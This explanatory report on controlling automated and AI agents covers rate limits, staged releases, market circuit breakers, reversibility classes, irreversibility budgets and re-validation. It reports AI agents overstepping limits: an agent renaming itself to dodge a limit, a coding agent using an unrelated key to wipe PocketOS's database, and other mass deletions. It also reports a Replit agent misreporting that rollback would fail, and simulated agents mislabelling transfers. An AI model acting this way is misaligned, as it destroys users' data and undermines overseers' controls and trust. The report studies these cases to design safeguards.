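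Malhotra also considers whether anyone would notice a mistake. If an agent wrongly switches a software test back on, the test fails and an engineer sees it, but if it wrongly switches one off, every check still passes and a bug may reach customers. The team therefore lets its agent switch tests on, because the detection delay in the loss formula is short for that action, and leaves switching them off to people.

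### An identity the agent cannot choose

A rate limit has to count actions against an identity. If an agent can state its own name, it can evade the limit by changing that name. Malhotra's example is an agent that uses up the allowance for "Sachin" and then calls itself "Sachin two", which has a full allowance. An agent could do this without bad intentions if it treated the refusal as an obstacle and tried another route.

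In Malhotra's design, every request from an agent passes through a proxy, a separate program that holds the real credentials and attaches the agent's identity to the request. The agent never handles either. Any jobs the agent starts, and any jobs those start in turn, inherit the same identity label, so the agent and its jobs can all draw on one allowance. The proxy can also label each session, which helps staff find the one that is misbehaving.

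A shared identity matters most when several agents do the same work. Suppose the retailer divides its 2,000 refunds an hour among four agents and gives each its own bucket with b = 250 and ρ = 500. Each agent decides 500 refunds an hour, which equals its refill rate, so none runs out of tokens. A faulty catalogue then costs the full £54,000, as if there were no limit. A single bucket for all four would limit the loss to £15,000.

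### Releasing a change in stages

A rate limit slows all of a system's work, including the parts that nobody has changed. Since many faults begin with an update, an organisation can instead restrict how far each update spreads at first. Malhotra's team, for example, lets an agent switch a new feature on for test systems and the company's own staff, then switch it off if bug reports arrive. The agent needs separate approval to release the feature to customers.

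On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its customers' Windows computers without a staged release. It released the update at 04:09 UTC and reversed it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports that the update crashed millions of computers in those 78 minutes, disrupting airlines, banks and healthcare.

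Reversing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not restart the ones that had crashed. Repairing those took much longer than reversing the update. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again, by the company's week-on-week comparison.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of update that was defined with 21 inputs, although the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. This did no harm for more than four months, because every test and every earlier update accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The July update required a specific value. When the program tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the update because its check was also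 based on 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the July update was Rapid Response Content, a separate category that CrowdStrike had designed to deliver at "operational speed" so that customers could respond to new attacks. After the crash, the company corrected the mismatch, made the program check the length of its list and began testing every update individually. It also began releasing Rapid Response Content in stages, first to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, with a waiting period at each stage to look for problems. Customers now have more control over when and where they receive these updates.

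A small first group is enough to reveal a fault that affects every computer, but it can easily miss a rare one. If a fault crashes one computer in a thousand, a first group of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one crash (1 − 0.999^1000). Monitoring also has to detect computers that have gone silent, because a crashed computer may send no error message.

Each stage must also last longer than a fault takes to appear. If the retailer had applied its faulty update to 5 per cent of refunds, the loss over 4.5 hours would have been £2,700 instead of £54,000. But if nobody had complained after an hour and it had then extended the update to all refunds, it would still have lost £42,600.

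Waiting between stages can leave customers exposed when an update is urgent. With four stages and three one-hour waits, most of CrowdStrike's customers would receive protection against a new attack three hours late. The July update was less urgent. CrowdStrike released it as part of regular operations to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The company was using its fast emergency route for routine updates as well.

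### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Stock and futures exchanges have more experience with automatic halts than any other kind of organisation, and researchers have studied the results for decades. Even a very short halt can work, and one of the most successful lasted five seconds.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, an event now known as the Flash Crash. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, reconstructed the day in a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length. All times below are Eastern.

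| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 | The program has sold about 35,000. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of offers to buy remain, under 1 per cent of the level that morning |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically pauses E-mini trading |
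| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices stabilise and then start to rise |
| 3:08 | E-mini prices are almost back to where they were before the fall |

The selling program had a kind of rate limit, a target of 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. But volume rises when a market panics, so this limit let the program sell faster just as buyers became scarce, whereas a fixed ceiling would not have risen with volume. The traders who normally bridge gaps between buyers and sellers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

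An automatic rule triggered the pause. CME's computers had detected that a chain of "stop" orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a given level, was about to push the price down by more than six index points, or roughly half a per cent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then held an auction to set a new price.

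CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to supply the missing orders. It has an interest in saying so, and we cannot tell from a single event what would have happened without the pause. But the timing supports its account. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 (FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*), yet the price rose. Since the largest seller was still active, the pause seems to have worked by bringing in buyers.

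Individual shares had no common rule of this kind, and many kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60 per cent away from the securities' 2:40 prices. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors' orders.

### When a thousand halts made prices worse

After the crash, the exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual stocks. In April 2013 they began replacing these with "limit up-limit down", which sets a band around each stock's recent price and prevents trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that stock pauses.

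On 24 August 2015, after bad economic news and turmoil in Asian markets, this system paused trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the pauses affected 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. These products are mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade on an exchange as a share does. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. That morning, separate safeguards against a sell-off had kept nearly half of the underlying shares from starting to trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so dealers could not tell what many funds were worth. Fund prices fell steeply and set off the pauses.

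Unlike in 2010, the pauses did not settle prices. The head of the brokerage Convergex told an SEC committee that market makers, the firms that usually stand ready to buy and sell, often stayed out of the auctions that restarted trading, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, a securities industry summary. A fund could therefore reopen at another poor price and be halted again. The exchanges also had no common procedure for restarting trading, as ICI, the investment funds' trade body, complained in *Traders, Start Your Engines*. If a fund's listing exchange had not reopened it within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it.

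Missing share prices do not explain everything. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although all Nasdaq shares had opened on time, and 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no halt.

Regulators kept the trading pauses but changed how they end. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), a stock stays paused until its main exchange has held a reopening auction, even if that takes more than ten minutes. No exchange may resume trading without a new price band. If a technical fault prevents the auction, other exchanges may resume trading without it. The main exchanges also agreed to extend an auction in steps, accepting a wider range of prices each time, until they can match buyers with sellers.

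The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the whole system permanent. It cites research by the SEC's economists, who found that the bands reduced extreme temporary price swings compared with the earlier pauses, though the result depended on the method used. When a stock reached the edge of its band, it stayed there for no more than five seconds in over 90 per cent of cases. Another study found more pauses and more cancelled trades in less heavily traded securities. The SEC suggests that faulty reference prices, since corrected, may have caused this.

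The order also shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. Before the order, the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading to allow for usual morning volatility, and they failed to prevent many plainly mistaken trades in that period. When the bands narrowed at 9:45, the change alone triggered pauses in stocks whose prices were not moving unusually. The exchanges proposed using the narrow bands from the start of trading. Past data suggested that this could quadruple the number of times stocks reached the edge of their bands, but the exchanges expected traders to adapt their orders. The SEC accepted the risk of extra pauses in return for fewer bad trades.

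### Whether halts calm or hasten selling

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. If the effect is strong, a halt can cause the fall it is meant to interrupt.

A US rule stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. These figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

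| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | Change by the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | The index rose to 5.5 per cent down, then fell | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | It recovered somewhat, then fell | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | It opened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | It fell further, then rallied | −5.2% |

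The group of exchanges and large financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. On three of the four days, however, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. That does not prove the halts failed, because bad news justified lower prices.

The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, looked for a magnet effect in detailed trading records from the same four days. Its researchers found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards.

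*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, by Vereckey, describes the less favourable view reached by Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and three co-authors. In their model, investors dislike holding shares they cannot sell during a halt, when more bad news may arrive. As a halt approaches, some sell, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. As the model predicted, E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020 became more volatile, and sharp falls more likely, as the market neared the threshold. But the market nears the threshold only after falling a long way that day, and panic alone could produce much the same pattern. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working in March 2020 and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

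Chinese evidence is also divided. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that limits on daily price moves calm trading, while *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) interprets a surge of sell orders near the lower limit as a magnet effect. China's only attempt at a market-wide halt, introduced in January 2016, had a 5 per cent threshold. The market reached it on two of the first four trading days, and China soon abolished the rule. Chen argues that the threshold was too tight for a market where prices normally move more than they do in America.

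South Korea had a similar problem in 2026. When futures prices move sharply, its exchange suspends program trading, in which computers place large batches of orders, for five minutes. By 29 July it had done this 43 times that year on the main KOSPI market, compared with 60 times in the previous 25 years (Money Today, 2026). The exchange stops all trading after larger falls. *Unprecedented Market Panic* (Park, 2026) reports that it did so on 28 and 29 July, the first time on consecutive days. On both days it had already suspended program trading, but prices kept falling. Critics quoted by The Korea Times (2026) say that orders pile up during the five minutes and flood in afterwards. *Do Korea's sidecars still work?* (Im, 2026) reports that doubts about the measure were growing by September.

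Full halts in Korea had mixed results. After a halt on 9 March, the market recovered part of its loss (The Financial News, *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker*, 2026). After another on 7 July, it fell a further 5.4 per cent on the next trading day, and The Financial News (2026) cites borrowed money and forced sales among the causes. A five-minute pause gives people time to place orders but does not reduce the debts that can force them to sell.

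Halts appear to help most when a price is falling because buyers have not had time to respond, as with the E-mini in 2010. They help less when investors have good reason to sell, and they can do harm when they hide prices that other traders need. The magnet effect is a smaller worry inside a single company such as the retailer, because its customers do not know a halt is near and would gain little by hurrying. But the trouble with restarting could easily recur there. If a halt stops the program that updates the retailer's stock levels, a sales agent may go on selling goods from an old list. An organisation therefore needs to decide which systems must stop together, and what each must check before it starts again.

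### Where limits fail

A rate limit keeps the loss small only while T is short. If nobody notices the retailer's fault, an agent limited to 500 refunds an hour still loses £3,000 an hour, or about £500,000 a week. A refill rate high enough for normal business will also let through any fault that leaves the volume normal. Robodebt's unlawful notices went out at the rate the department had planned, so an ordinary rate limit would not have stopped them. A weekly or monthly cap can force someone to look at the decisions, but only checking the results will show that they are wrong.

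A limit on the number of actions also ignores how much damage each one can do. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a live database and its backups belonging to PocketOS, which makes software that rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* reports that the agent, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its credentials during routine work, looked for a way around it and found a key in an unrelated file. The founder said the key was meant for routine tasks, not for deleting databases. A cap of ten deletions an hour would not have prevented the loss, and a cap tied to the agent's own credentials would not have counted a deletion made with somebody else's key.

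A limit can also block the right response in an emergency. Suppose a security agent may disconnect ten computers immediately and ten more each hour, which is ample on a normal day. If an intruder reaches 200 computers, the agent needs 19 hours to disconnect them all, while the intruder keeps working. The company could set a much higher limit for this one action, since a computer disconnected by mistake is easy to reconnect, or let a person on duty lift the limit.

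Staff need to be able to use an override of this kind quickly at any hour, but its use has to be conspicuous enough that it doesn't become a habit. Some of Citigroup's traders changed an order-size limit hundreds of times without approval. If staff override a limit that often, either the limit is too low for ordinary work or nobody is enforcing it, and the company needs to find out which before the next fault.

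## Reversibility and how to budget for it

Under a rate limit, deleting a test file counts the same as deleting a customer database. To limit damage as well as activity, an organisation has to work out how much of each action's effect it could undo.

### Restoration, compensation and irreversible actions

Exact restoration puts everything back as it was. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it:

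- Someone or something saved the full previous state.
- Whoever acted already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An audit log that records a customer's old address meets the first condition, but the agent may still lack permission to change the address back. Deleting a mistaken announcement fails the third condition because people have already read it. The third condition also explains why restoring a wrongly removed post does not repair all the harm.

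An action that cannot be undone exactly may still be compensable, and if it is not, it is irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi turned these distinctions into five classes and used them to classify 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing | Let the agent act | 333 |
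| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Let the agent act, then notify someone | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask first, or use an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act without authorisation | 115 |

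Among the agent tools that Waghmare and Sufi counted, 203 change something. Of these, 57 per cent are irreversible and only 15 per cent are exactly restorable. Anthropic found that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, but it counted the actions agents took rather than the tools they could use.

The classes in the table are draft judgements that Waghmare and Sufi made with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, and only 75 of those ratings (50.7 per cent) matched the draft. Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them, so the match rate doesn't measure accuracy. The sample included every tool from the two rarest classes, where the ratings disagreed most, so weighting each class by its share of the 536 tools would raise the match to about 74 per cent.

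In 67 of the 73 disagreements, Sufi chose a class that was harder to reverse than the draft did. The draft listed 31 tools as restorable, and Sufi agreed about only one of them. Many of the differences came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change. An organisation should therefore test any claim that an action is restorable before relying on it.

### When undo erases a colleague's work

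Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a file after a colleague had also edited it. Restoring a saved copy undid the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A second method compared the saved copy with the later versions. If the colleague had changed a different paragraph, this method removed only the agent's edit. If the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

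The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so it would have passed as a perfect recovery in a check against that state. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, the command meant to undo the agent's last change removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

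These were small, artificial tests in which nobody edited at the same moment, so they cannot show how often undo destroys work in practice. But a long detection delay gives colleagues more time to build on a faulty change. The loss formula treats u, the share of the cost that the organisation recovers, as constant, but in a shared file or database u probably falls as the delay grows.

### Compensating steps

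Database designers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A transaction is a group of database changes that must either all succeed or all fail. One way to guarantee this is to lock other users out of the affected records until the transaction ends, but then a transaction that runs for hours holds up many shorter ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones. If the series cannot finish, the database runs "compensating transactions" to make up for the steps already taken.

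Suppose the retailer's sales agent charges a customer's card, reserves the last sofa in stock and tries to book a courier. If no courier is available, the system releases the sofa and refunds the card. The accounts balance again, but another customer may have seen "sold out" in the meantime and bought a sofa elsewhere.

Several agent systems use this method, including two described in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026). SagaLLM prepares compensating steps when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of its agents' actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a measure of the problem's severity gets worse.

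In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use compensation to handle users changing their minds halfway through a task. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and cannot simply be undone. It keeps the work before that action, reverses or compensates for what followed, and makes a new plan from there. In about 1,000 runs with simulated tools, the results were as good as starting again, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer steps.

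Zhai and colleagues also argue that better planning cannot help an agent once it has taken an irreversible action. Developers can instead change the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a cancel function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

Researchers disagree about which actions are compensable. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would call an email to an outsider irreversible because the recipient has it. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it contained a patient's medical records, so the classification depends on the content as well as the tool.

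Before the agent acts, Kang and colleagues' own system assembles a sequence of undo steps, gives each a score from 0 to 1, and blocks the action if the weakest step scores below 0.8. They tested it with six AI models on airline, retail and telecoms tasks. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, while the two strongest models lost more than 0.2 points on a 0–1 scale in retail. A system that blocks whatever it cannot undo will also block some actions that customers want. The scores measured task completion, not how much harm the blocks prevented.

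Another approach is to save a copy before every destructive action. *Parallax* (2026) proposes this for file changes and database writes. It notes that saved copies cannot reverse effects outside the system, and recommends human approval for those.

A well-designed display of undo options can make users more confident without making recovery more likely. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. The 37 participants in their study felt more able to recover from mistakes and trusted the system more, although the researchers had kept the agent's results the same. This extra confidence is useful only if the labels are right.

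### Two kinds of reversibility budget

"Reversibility budget" has no settled definition. It can mean a limit on the total irreversible effect a system may cause in a given period, or a limit on the resources needed to undo any single action.

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each action gets a score for irreversibility from 0 to 1. When the sum of the scores reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have a limit of 5 each and a joint limit of 25. Without the joint limit, the drones could reach a total of 40 while each stayed within its own limit.

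In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) call an action k-bounded reversible if the agent can undo it at a cost of no more than k, the per-action ceiling. Because an action can have several outcomes, they measure that cost in two ways. A weak bound takes the lowest-cost successful way back from each outcome and uses the highest of these costs. A strong bound covers the highest-cost course that recovery could take.

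Their example is a shopping agent for which returning an item costs 10 and every other step costs 1. Adding an item to the basket has a strong bound of 1, because one step restores the earlier state whether the addition succeeds or fails. If an order has shipped, the agent must return the item, search for it again and put it back in the basket, at a total cost of 12. But the item may become unavailable before it reaches the basket, and the agent may have to repeat the search any number of times. Placing an order therefore has a weak bound of 12 and no strong bound.

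With k set at 5, the agent may fill the basket but must ask before ordering. With k at 20, whether it must ask depends on which bound the company uses. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that a person should approve any action that lacks an acceptable strong bound, since a weak bound guarantees only that recovery within that bound is possible.

A ceiling on the cost of reversing each action doesn't limit the total cost. If each refund costs £2 to reverse, all of them pass a £5 ceiling, but reversing 2,000 would cost £4,000. A cap on the total would limit this, but by itself it would let an agent spend the whole allowance on one disastrous action. An organisation can use both by having the system check each action against the ceiling before deducting its reversal cost from the total allowance.

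### A budget for the refund agent

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) turns the cap on total loss into a working procedure. The version below follows that design but refills the budget only after a review, not on a timetable as Mohammadi's does.

1. Classify the action from the tool or payment service it uses. Treat anything unrecognised as belonging to the most expensive class it could fit.
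2. Estimate the loss that would remain after all attempts at recovery.
3. Deduct that amount from a shared balance before the action takes place.
4. If the balance is too low, hold the action and send it to a person.
5. If the system cancels the action or recovers more than expected, credit the difference.
6. Refill the balance once a person has checked a sample of recent actions and found no fault.

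Suppose the larger retailer's agent pays half of its 2,000 hourly refunds as store credit and half by bank transfer, at £50 each. The retailer can cancel most wrong credits before customers spend them, so it loses an average of £10 on each. It loses the full £50 on each wrong transfer. The average loss across all wrong refunds is £30, which matches the 40 per cent recovery rate in the earlier calculations.

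The agent cannot identify which refunds are wrong, so the retailer has to charge part of every refund to the budget, based on the share of refunds it fears might be wrong. The table shows the result for a £15,000 budget that nobody refills.

| Assumed share wrong | Charge per credit | Charge per transfer | Budget lasts | Loss if 20% are wrong | Loss if all are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £0.10 | £0.50 | 25 hours | £300,000 | £1,500,000 |
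| 20% | £2 | £10 | 75 minutes | £15,000 | £75,000 |
| 100% | £10 | £50 | 15 minutes | £3,000 | £15,000 |

Only the highest charge keeps the loss from every possible fault within £15,000, and it requires a review every 15 minutes. If each review covers 14 refunds at three minutes each, the reviews take 2.8 hours of staff time per hour, or about three people. A retailer that prepares for a 20 per cent fault needs less than a quarter of that staff time, but accepts a loss above £15,000 if an update makes every refund wrong.

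A rate limit's allowance refills whether or not anyone has checked the agent. Under this budget, an unchecked agent runs out of money and stops. The drawback is that an agent that is working properly also stops if nobody checks it, and customers then wait until morning.

A careless or unlucky review weakens the protection. A sample of 14 misses a fault that affects 20 per cent of cases about 4 per cent of the time, and the reviewers would then refill the balance and expose another £15,000 to the fault.

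Mohammadi tested a shared budget in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss. A price alert then prompted many agents to buy at once. With only individual limits, the agents exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times that amount on average, but they never exceeded it when they shared a budget.

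Mohammadi also tried a halt that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the limit. It kept losses within 3 per cent of the limit when the information arrived instantly, but when the information was delayed, losses reached 2.2 times the limit. Deducting the expected loss beforehand avoids this problem but also blocks useful work. The budget allowed only 14 per cent of the purchases in the sudden rush, and some of those it blocked might have been good.

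### How a wrong classification defeats the budget

Suppose the retailer charges for a 20 per cent fault, but somebody has listed bank transfers as store credit. Each transfer now uses £2 of the budget instead of £10, so the budget lasts three and three-quarter hours instead of 75 minutes. A 20 per cent fault costs £45,000 before the budget runs out, and the account shows the agent within its limit the whole time.

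In Mohammadi's simulation, agents that passed off final transfers as refundable exceeded the limit in 77 per cent of runs. Setting all charges at half their proper level led agents to exceed it in 32 per cent. Charges that are too high are easier to notice, because the system refuses legitimate work and people complain, so the retailer should err on the high side.

In Mohammadi's design, the system, rather than the agent, determines the class of each action from the tool and service the agent actually uses, then checks it against the receipt. This stops an agent from mislabelling a transfer, but it cannot correct a mistake in the list of classes. Sufi disagreed with 30 of the 31 "restorable" labels, which suggests that such mistakes could be common.

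A correct classification can also go out of date during an emergency. When Mohammadi cut the recoverable share from 75 to 25 per cent during the rush, the agents exceeded the limit in 59 per cent of runs. Something similar could happen to the retailer if thousands of customers received unexpected store credit and hurried to spend it.

Some losses cannot be budgeted in pounds. Mohammadi suggests that a company may need separate budgets for money, exposed data and lost service, because a large refund allowance should not permit the leak of a medical record. Waghmare and Sufi's policy gives the agent no allowance for actions such as leaking a record.

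### How long an action stays reversible

The unrecoverable loss also depends on when somebody finds the mistake. A company can cheaply undo an action that it catches before the undo window closes, but it should count on this in its budget only if the window is longer than the detection and intervention delays combined.

Knight Capital's trades in August 2012 show how narrow the right to undo can be. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and only those at least 30 per cent above or below the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* reports that the exchange cancelled trades in KWK stock at $5.91 or more, so a mistaken purchase at $5.90 would have stood.

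Knight asked the SEC to excuse it from more of the trades, without success (Associated Press, in Lincoln Daily News, 2012). Its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said that "by any definition this was an error". He later argued that a mistake by a few employees should not put a whole firm at risk (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches*, 2012). Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, saw no good reason to spread the cost of Knight's technology mistakes across the market (Financial Planning, *Schapiro*).

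Joyce was right that the trades were mistakes, but the people on the other side had made real trades and might already have acted on them. Cancelling the trades would have passed some of Knight's loss to them. A fixed rule based on price also lets traders know quickly which trades will stand, without waiting for an inquiry into who made a mistake.

Knight therefore had to compensate by trading in the opposite direction. By the next day it had closed the whole position at a loss of about $440 million, according to its statement (Knight Capital Group, 2012). *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (The New York Times, 2012) attributes the loss to selling overvalued shares back at lower prices. In Canonaco and colleagues' terms, a share purchase usually has no useful strong bound, because nobody knows in advance how far the price will fall before the buyer can sell.

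In the United States, the time between a trade and the exchange of money and shares was three business days in 2012 and has been one since May 2024. Firms use this time to find and correct wrong account details or quantities, and they now have less of it. It never gave them a right to cancel, because a trade binds both sides from the start.

Many payments leave almost no time to catch a mistake. EU rules require banks in the euro area to offer instant transfers, which reach the recipient within ten seconds. In *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, fintechpov writes that a mistake by an AI agent "has no rollback" on payment systems that cannot reverse a transfer.

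Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate. This helps only if the bank becomes suspicious before it sends the money. It also would not cover the retailer's wrong refunds, because those are mistakes rather than fraud.

The retailer can give itself time to cancel a refund by holding each one for a day before paying it, and each refund could then count for very little against the budget. Honest customers would wait a day longer for their money, but the retailer could pay small refunds at once and hold only the large ones.

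### Deleted databases

An agent can destroy data much faster than it can lose money through refunds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code deleted about 470 files a second. In April 2026, an agent wiped PocketOS's database and backups with one command in nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane.

The backups disappeared because Railway, which hosted the data, had built its system to erase them along with the database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database or the backups. Within days it restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

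The data was recovered, but PocketOS could not have restored it by itself, so Waghmare and Sufi's scheme would class the deletion as hard to recover rather than irreversible. The recovery came too late for some of PocketOS's customers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, during which some rental businesses could hardly operate.

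An agent's own account of what it can undo is unreliable. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which provides tools for building software, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and it worked.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season and months of work.

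The PocketOS case suggests two precautions. The first is to keep a backup that no command available to the agent can reach, including commands that use a key it might find in an unrelated file. The second is to delay deletion. Railway already waited 48 hours before some deletions, and after the incident it extended the delay to more of them. Nobody can stop a nine-second deletion by hand, but a customer will usually notice within two days that a database has disappeared.

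## Periodic re-validation

Re-validation means testing again, on a schedule or after a change, whether a system in use should keep its permissions. It is needed because an organisation sets limits, budgets and permissions from what it knows at the time, and they can become wrong even if nobody changes them. For example, the larger retailer's limit of 555 refunds an hour assumes an average refund of £50. If the retailer starts selling furniture and the average rises to £150, the same fault will cost about £45,000 instead of £15,000.

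### Why a passed test goes out of date

In the furniture example, the world around the system changed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists several such changes that can make a bank's model perform worse, including new products, different clients and shifting market conditions. A control can also perform worse when conditions return to normal. In May 2022, Citigroup still had not reviewed a trading control it had loosened for the turmoil of March 2020.

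Replacing the model inside an agent is a more obvious change, because the earlier tests were run on a different model. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of their instructions. Instructions refined for one model may therefore work less well with the next, even if the new model is better on average.

Tools and data can also change while the model stays the same, as when the refund agent's catalogue changed. At CrowdStrike, a hidden mismatch caused no harm until an update required the missing input.

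The way people rely on a system may also change. Suppose 5 per cent of the refund agent's proposals are wrong and clerks catch four-fifths of those, so 1 per cent of refunds go wrong. A year later the clerks trust the agent more and catch only one-fifth of its errors. Now 4 per cent of refunds go wrong, but a test of the agent alone would show no difference. The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misuse it.

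### Testing by the calendar or after a change

If a system changes every six weeks and its owner validates it once a year, eight or nine changes pass between validations. If one change in twenty introduces a fault that only a full validation would reveal, the chance of at least one such fault in eight changes is about 34 per cent. When the first change comes six weeks after a validation, a faulty change stays in use for 25 weeks on average before the next validation.

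Testing after every change removes most of that wait but takes more work. If the system changes every six weeks and each validation occupies a team for three, testing after every change takes about 26 weeks of the team's time a year, compared with three for a yearly test. If each validation takes eight weeks, a single team cannot keep up with the changes.

Some problems never trigger a test, because nobody records a change.

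| What happens | Yearly test | Test after each recorded change |
|---|---|---|
| A new model replaces the old one | May find a fault up to a year late | Can find it before the model goes into use |
| Customers' behaviour shifts slowly | Can find the effect at the next test | Misses it |
| Staff make many small adjustments | Tests their combined effect | Misses them if staff class each one as minor |
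| A supplier alters its service without telling anyone | Can find the effect at the next test | Misses it |
| Staff stop checking the system's work | Finds this only if the test includes the staff | Misses it |

An organisation therefore needs both kinds of test. To limit the work, it can run a short test after every change and a full validation after important changes and once a year. It can also test when monitoring shows, for example, a refusal rate outside its usual range, which helps detect slow shifts that would not appear in change records.

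### What a trigger depends on

Someone has to decide which changes require a new test. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines a material change as "any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of a trading algorithm, system or strategy. Its examples include new decision rules, use in a new market, a different data feed, an altered alert threshold and the retraining of a machine-learning component. The briefing is not binding, but firms can use it as a checklist.

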